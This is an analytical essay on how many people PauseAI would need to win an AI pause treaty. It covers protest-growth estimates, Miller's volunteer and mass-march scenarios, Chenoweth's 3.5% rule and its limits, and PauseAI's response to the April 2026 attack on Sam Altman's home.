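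## How many people would be enough: doubling protests, a million marchers and the 3.5% rule

PauseAI's published growth plan sets no target for the number of people needed to win a pause. Miller has sketched two ways PauseAI UK could push the British government towards a treaty, one with 10,000 dedicated volunteers and the other with a single march of a million people. Both depend on the movement growing very quickly for years.

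### Protests that double every seven months

Miller pictures the population as a bell curve. Some people need little evidence before they worry about superhuman AI, a few need a great deal, and most fall in between. He expects the number of people who worry to grow roughly in step with AI's abilities. In early 2026 he reported that PauseAI UK's protests had been doubling in size about every seven months.

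A bell curve does not produce steady doubling by itself. Suppose one person in 1,000 is worried now, and the evidence grows each year by one standard deviation, the usual measure of a bell curve's spread. The worried share would rise to 1.8% after one year, 14% after two and 46% after three, growing eighteenfold in the first year but only about threefold in the third. The model also predicts how many people are worried, not how many will attend protests, and Miller accepts that turning worry into organised action takes work.

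A commenter on Miller's plan doubted that the protests had followed the pattern. Turnout was the same in November 2023 and May 2024, and it was low in February 2025. The commenter left out Pull the Plug's half of the February 2026 crowd and put turnout at roughly 20, 20, 40 and 150, which is too few points to establish an exponential trend.

The doubling time depends on whether the final figure is 150 or 300. Growth from 20 to 300 in 27 months means a doubling about every seven months, which matches Miller's figure, while growth from 20 to 150 over the same period means a doubling about every nine months.

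Miller called the objections "basically valid" and said he had not meant the seven months as a precise number. He thought 150 was a bit low, because many marchers supported both groups and PauseAI had more sign-ups than Pull the Plug. But he called the figure of 300 highly uncertain, since nobody could see the whole crowd at once. His main claim was that the protests were growing and the growth was speeding up.

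The London rally of November 2026 came after Miller made this claim, so it provides a test. If crowds double every seven months, a march of 300 would grow to about 730 people in nine months (300 × 2^(9/7)). The table shows the doubling time implied by each combination of figures. For the November rally, it uses PauseAI's count of 1,000 and an assumed 400 for the press report of "hundreds".

| Crowd in February 2026 | Crowd in November 2026 | Implied doubling time |
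|---|---|---|
| 300 (everyone) | 1,000 | 5 months |
| 300 (everyone) | 400 | 22 months |
| 150 (PauseAI's share) | 1,000 | 3 months |
| 150 (PauseAI's share) | 400 | 6 months |

Three of the four results show growth at least as fast as Miller's trend, so the rally is slight evidence in his favour. The September news coverage came between the two protests, and one rally after an unusual burst of publicity is a poor guide to how much larger the next one will be. Miller had also set a more modest target of a protest at least twice as large as February's, held around a London conference within about six months. A crowd of 1,000 would have been large enough, but a few months late.

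### Ten thousand lobbyists or a million marchers

Miller's model for the 10,000 volunteers is the American sugar industry. He quotes a politician who made a rude joke to a sugar lobbyist about what the industry cost taxpayers. For the next five weeks, the politician got calls from people with ties to the industry, including makers of pumps, plugs or boxes for sugar producers and mayors whose towns depended on it.

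Miller wants 20 PauseAI volunteers in each of Britain's 650 constituencies, or 13,000 people in all, to write to their MP and turn up together at meetings. The volunteers would press for an AI bill and send politicians PauseAI's view whenever AI came up. After a serious AI incident they would contact every major newspaper and protest daily outside Downing Street until the prime minister opened talks on a global pause.

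Miller gave PauseAI UK about a 20% chance of reaching 10,000 dedicated volunteers before transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society as deeply as the industrial revolution did. He thought the chance would be around 50% with ten staff. He counted anyone who gave five hours a month, including time at protests, as a dedicated volunteer. He could fairly reliably call on roughly 100 people, and growing from 100 to 10,000 takes between six and seven doublings, or almost four years at his rate of doubling.

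The comparison with sugar is imperfect because the people who rang the politician feared for their own jobs and towns, and few people have such a direct personal stake in an AI treaty. AI companies and their suppliers have a direct stake in preventing one. Da Rui and Fournes acknowledge that the industry can afford concentrated, well-funded pressure, while worried but unorganised citizens exert almost none.

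In Miller's other scenario, protests keep doubling every seven months and chapters open in every major British city. Then an AI catastrophe short of extinction makes millions of people fear for their lives. PauseAI UK immediately announces a march, its volunteers share the sign-up page, and a million people come to Westminster. The prime minister has to respond and agrees to open negotiations.

The commenter put the chance of all this at about 0.5%, multiplying a 50% chance that the doubling continues, a 10% chance of a catastrophe big enough to multiply the crowds, and a 10% chance that the government acts on the protest. The commenter added that the value of funding PauseAI UK would be lower still, because such a march might happen without it and Britain might not be able to bring about a treaty anyway.

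Miller replied that the last two probabilities were not independent, since a government frightened by a catastrophe would be much more likely to act. He put the chance of a suitable catastrophe at 30% and called the chance of a government response after one "fairly high". But the commenter had asked how likely the government was to act on the protest, which already assumes that the catastrophe has happened, so the probabilities can be multiplied. Miller and the commenter mainly disagree about how large they are. Miller's 30% and the commenter's other figures give 1.5%. If "fairly high" means 50%, the result is 7.5%.

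Even a million marchers might not be enough. In February 2003, about a million people marched in London against the coming invasion of Iraq, but Britain joined the invasion the next month.

### From 1,000 to a million

Getting from 1,000 people to a million takes ten doublings. At seven months each, that is 70 months, or nearly six years, so the march would be in September 2032. If the November crowd was really 400, the march would take place in the middle of 2033.

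Miller's scenario depends on a catastrophe because steady growth would probably be too slow. Following a forecast by the AI Futures Project, the commenter assumed that AI would outperform top human experts in February 2029. By then, doubling every seven months would have turned 300 marchers into only about 10,000. A catastrophe would have to multiply that crowd by a hundred to produce a million.

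The surge of September 2026 multiplied turnout by far less. Even if 1,000 people came in November, that was only about 1.4 times what the seven-month trend predicted. However, the September news consisted mostly of warnings, and a disaster that had hurt people could bring out many more. Miller prefers to measure the time available in AI progress instead of years because he expects faster progress to bring faster recruitment, but this helps only if recruitment keeps up with the progress.

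### Where the 3.5% rule comes from

Protesters who want a target number often use the 3.5% rule, which comes from the Harvard political scientist Erica Chenoweth. *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule* (Chenoweth, 2024) describes it as the claim that no government has withstood a challenge by 3.5% of its population during a peak event. In Britain, with about 69 million people, that would be about 2.4 million, or 2,400 times as many as attended November's rally.

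The rule grew out of a data set that Stephan and Chenoweth presented in *Why Civil Resistance Works* in 2008. It covered 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. They defined a campaign as a series of observable, continuous tactics in pursuit of a political objective, usually with recognisable leaders and often with a name. Nearly all aimed to bring down a regime, end a foreign occupation or break away from a state. They left out major social and economic campaigns, including the American civil rights movement.

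Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan counted a campaign as successful if it achieved its stated objective within two years of ending and had a discernible effect on the outcome. By this standard, 53% of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. Chenoweth's later work uses a stricter limit of one year from the campaign's peak.

Chenoweth based the 3.5% rule on the number of people who took part in the largest single event, usually a mass demonstration. The crowd is usually "the tip of the iceberg", with much wider support behind it, according to the Commons Library, an online collection for campaigners. Large numbers also disrupt the economy and the government, and they can persuade members of the elite that the movement is about to win and they should change sides.

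Nonviolence helps a movement reach such numbers because more people can join when they need no weapon, face less physical risk and do not have to accept killing. Organisers can also work in the open. Stephan and Chenoweth argue that violent repression of peaceful protesters tends to backfire by bringing sympathisers onto the streets and dividing the government's supporters. Among campaigns that faced a violent crackdown, nonviolent ones were more than six times as likely to succeed as violent ones. But nonviolence had no statistically significant effect on whether soldiers and police changed sides.

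The data have a bias that matters for a group as small as PauseAI. Stephan and Chenoweth warn that large, mature campaigns get reported most, while campaigns that governments crushed early are missing. Movements that never grew are missing too. The success rates therefore describe movements that had already become large, and don't show how likely a group of a few hundred people is to become one.

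Chenoweth has also qualified the rule since it first became popular. A movement in Bahrain failed between 2011 and 2014 even though more than 6% of the population took part at its peak, and the Center for American Progress, a think tank, lists Brunei in 1962 as another exception. Most successful nonviolent movements never reached 3.5%. Chenoweth thinks organisation, momentum and strategic leadership are probably as important as size, and warns that reaching 3.5% without wider public support does not guarantee success. The movements in the data were also not aiming for 3.5%, because nobody had heard of the rule yet. A crowd that organisers assemble to reach a threshold may have less support behind it than one of the same size that grew out of years of organising.

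Recent movements have done worse. *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (Chenoweth, 2020) reports that fewer than 34% of nonviolent revolutions had succeeded since 2010, compared with as many as 65% in the 1990s. Average peak participation had fallen from 2.7% of the population to 1.3%. In Britain, 1.3% would be about 900,000 people, close to the size of Miller's imagined march.

### Whether the rule fits a treaty on AI

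Extinction Rebellion built its strategy on the 3.5% rule. Matthews (2020), in *Social movements and the (mis)use of research*, criticised this because the campaigns in the data fought autocratic regimes and occupying armies, while Extinction Rebellion works in liberal democracies. The New World's *The 3.5% rule needs protesting* adds that overthrowing a government is a much simpler aim than securing a complex climate policy. Both objections apply to PauseAI, which also works mostly in democracies and wants a policy at least as complex.

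A pause might take fewer people than a revolution, because a prime minister who signs a treaty on AI stays in office and may even gain votes, while a dictator who gives in usually loses power. Stephan and Chenoweth also found that campaigns against more democratic governments were somewhat more likely to succeed. The European protests against genetically modified crops in the late 1990s, which *Go Mobilize* studied, drew far less than 3.5% of the population, yet the European Union approved no new modified crops for several years.

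But that halt applied within one bloc, and PauseAI wants an agreement that binds rival powers. A march in London puts pressure only on the British government, so even if the 3.5% rule held perfectly, success there would only bring Britain into negotiations. Reaching 3.5% in the United States would take about 12 million people, and in China almost 50 million, under a government that does not tolerate mass protest.

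PauseAI's methods also differ from those in the data. Stephan and Chenoweth define nonviolent struggle as action outside the usual political channels and distinguish it from lobbying and electioneering, which make up much of PauseAI's work. Chenoweth thinks recent movements rely too heavily on demonstrations and neglect general strikes and mass civil disobedience, which put more pressure on a government. PauseAI does not organise civil disobedience, so a PauseAI march of 2.4 million might have less force than the crowds from which Chenoweth derived the rule.

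One critic of AI protests argued that protest works best against simple, widespread political oppression, and that progress on complex technical questions comes from experts inside institutions. The critic's example was the environmental movement, which had big successes but also opposed nuclear power. A defender of the protests cited the abolitionists, the suffragettes and the civil rights movement in reply. Those movements had moral demands that anyone could understand, and PauseAI is trying to make a technical problem just as simple with its slogan.

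### The group that does use the rule

PauseAI's leaders do not seem to rely on the 3.5% rule. It does not appear on the group's pages about growth and theory of change, and Miller's march of a million would be only about 1.4% of the British population. Stop AI, a separate American organisation that wants a permanent ban on AI smarter than humans, does plan around the rule. UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) reports that two of the people behind Stop AI met through PauseAI and shared an interest in civil resistance and direct action, which PauseAI does not allow.

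Stop AI's proposal describes its plan as "very simple". It aims to mobilize 3.5% of the population through civil disobedience and ordinary protests, first in the United States and then in China and Russia. To make the research behind the 3.5% rule fit, the proposal calls the American government tyrannical for failing to protect people from AI. It also treats polls showing majorities against superintelligence as a sign that the target is within reach, although polls have not predicted turnout at PauseAI's protests well.

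Da Rui and Fournes draw on the sociologist Charles Tilly to explain why numbers matter. In Tilly's account, political leaders take notice of a movement that displays worthiness (roughly, that its members seem respectable and deserve a hearing), unity, numbers and commitment. His criteria include no threshold, so a small movement can partly make up for its size by being united and committed.

Da Rui and Fournes expect most of PauseAI's influence to come from numbers, commitment and a consistent message. Experienced volunteers who meet politicians can show the movement's worthiness, so it matters less if ordinary supporters write clumsy letters. They argue that politicians judge a large batch of letters by how many there are and how much effort went into them. Da Rui and Fournes also want tools that let supporters register their concern in a minute, but a message that takes a minute shows little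 commitment. To raise its numbers quickly, PauseAI may have to accept weaker evidence that people care.

Ruud Wouters of the University of Amsterdam tested Tilly's idea in a 2019 study of Belgian citizens, according to Waging Nonviolence, a publication about protest movements. Wouters found that support for asylum demonstrators varied a great deal with how they came across on Tilly's criteria. Asylum demonstrations are closer to PauseAI's situation than revolutions are, but the study measured what the public thought of protesters, not whether a government changed its policy.

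### Nonviolence and the attack of April 2026

PauseAI asks everyone at its protests to follow a code of conduct that bans physical and verbal aggression and requires respect for the police and bystanders. Its reasons are partly practical, as it considers violence "the quickest way to undermine our message". Da Rui and Fournes also want PauseAI's protests to look mainstream, because they think the group would lose its credibility if it became known for rebellion.

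Research from democracies gives some support to this view. Omar Wasow of Princeton found that nonviolent civil rights protests in the 1960s were followed by more votes for the Democrats, which was broadly what the protesters wanted, while violent ones were followed by more votes for the Republicans. *Do protests work?*, a research review, also discusses a 2021 meta-analysis in which people who read about nonviolent protests became more supportive of the cause, but it cautions that what people say in an experiment may not match what they do outside it.

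On 10 April 2026 somebody attacked the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, with a Molotov cocktail. Police arrested a 20-year-old man, and some online commentators called him a PauseAI activist. In its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026), PauseAI condemned the attack and "all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment", and wished Altman and his family safety.

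The man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home had joined PauseAI's public Discord server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages there. According to Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026), PauseAI said that he had no role in the group and that none of the messages explicitly called for violence, though one had been flagged as "ambiguous". Discord later banned him for his behaviour elsewhere. PauseAI and Stop AI both faced questions about the attack, and both said he had never been a member (Goldman, *Pause AI and Stop AI*, 2026). In July, ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported that a judge had set a date for his preliminary hearing and that new details had emerged about his mental health.

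PauseAI's account is consistent with how it recruits, since anyone can join the Discord server without becoming a member. But PauseAI also encourages volunteers to work in public channels, so newcomers can help easily, but it is hard to keep anyone out. Organisers can know most people in a crowd of 150, but they could not vet a million marchers, and one violent person could dominate news coverage of a peaceful protest.

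The attack does not seem to have stopped PauseAI from growing, since the September sign-ups and the November rally both came later. But both were in Britain, and the attack was in California, where it may have put more people off.
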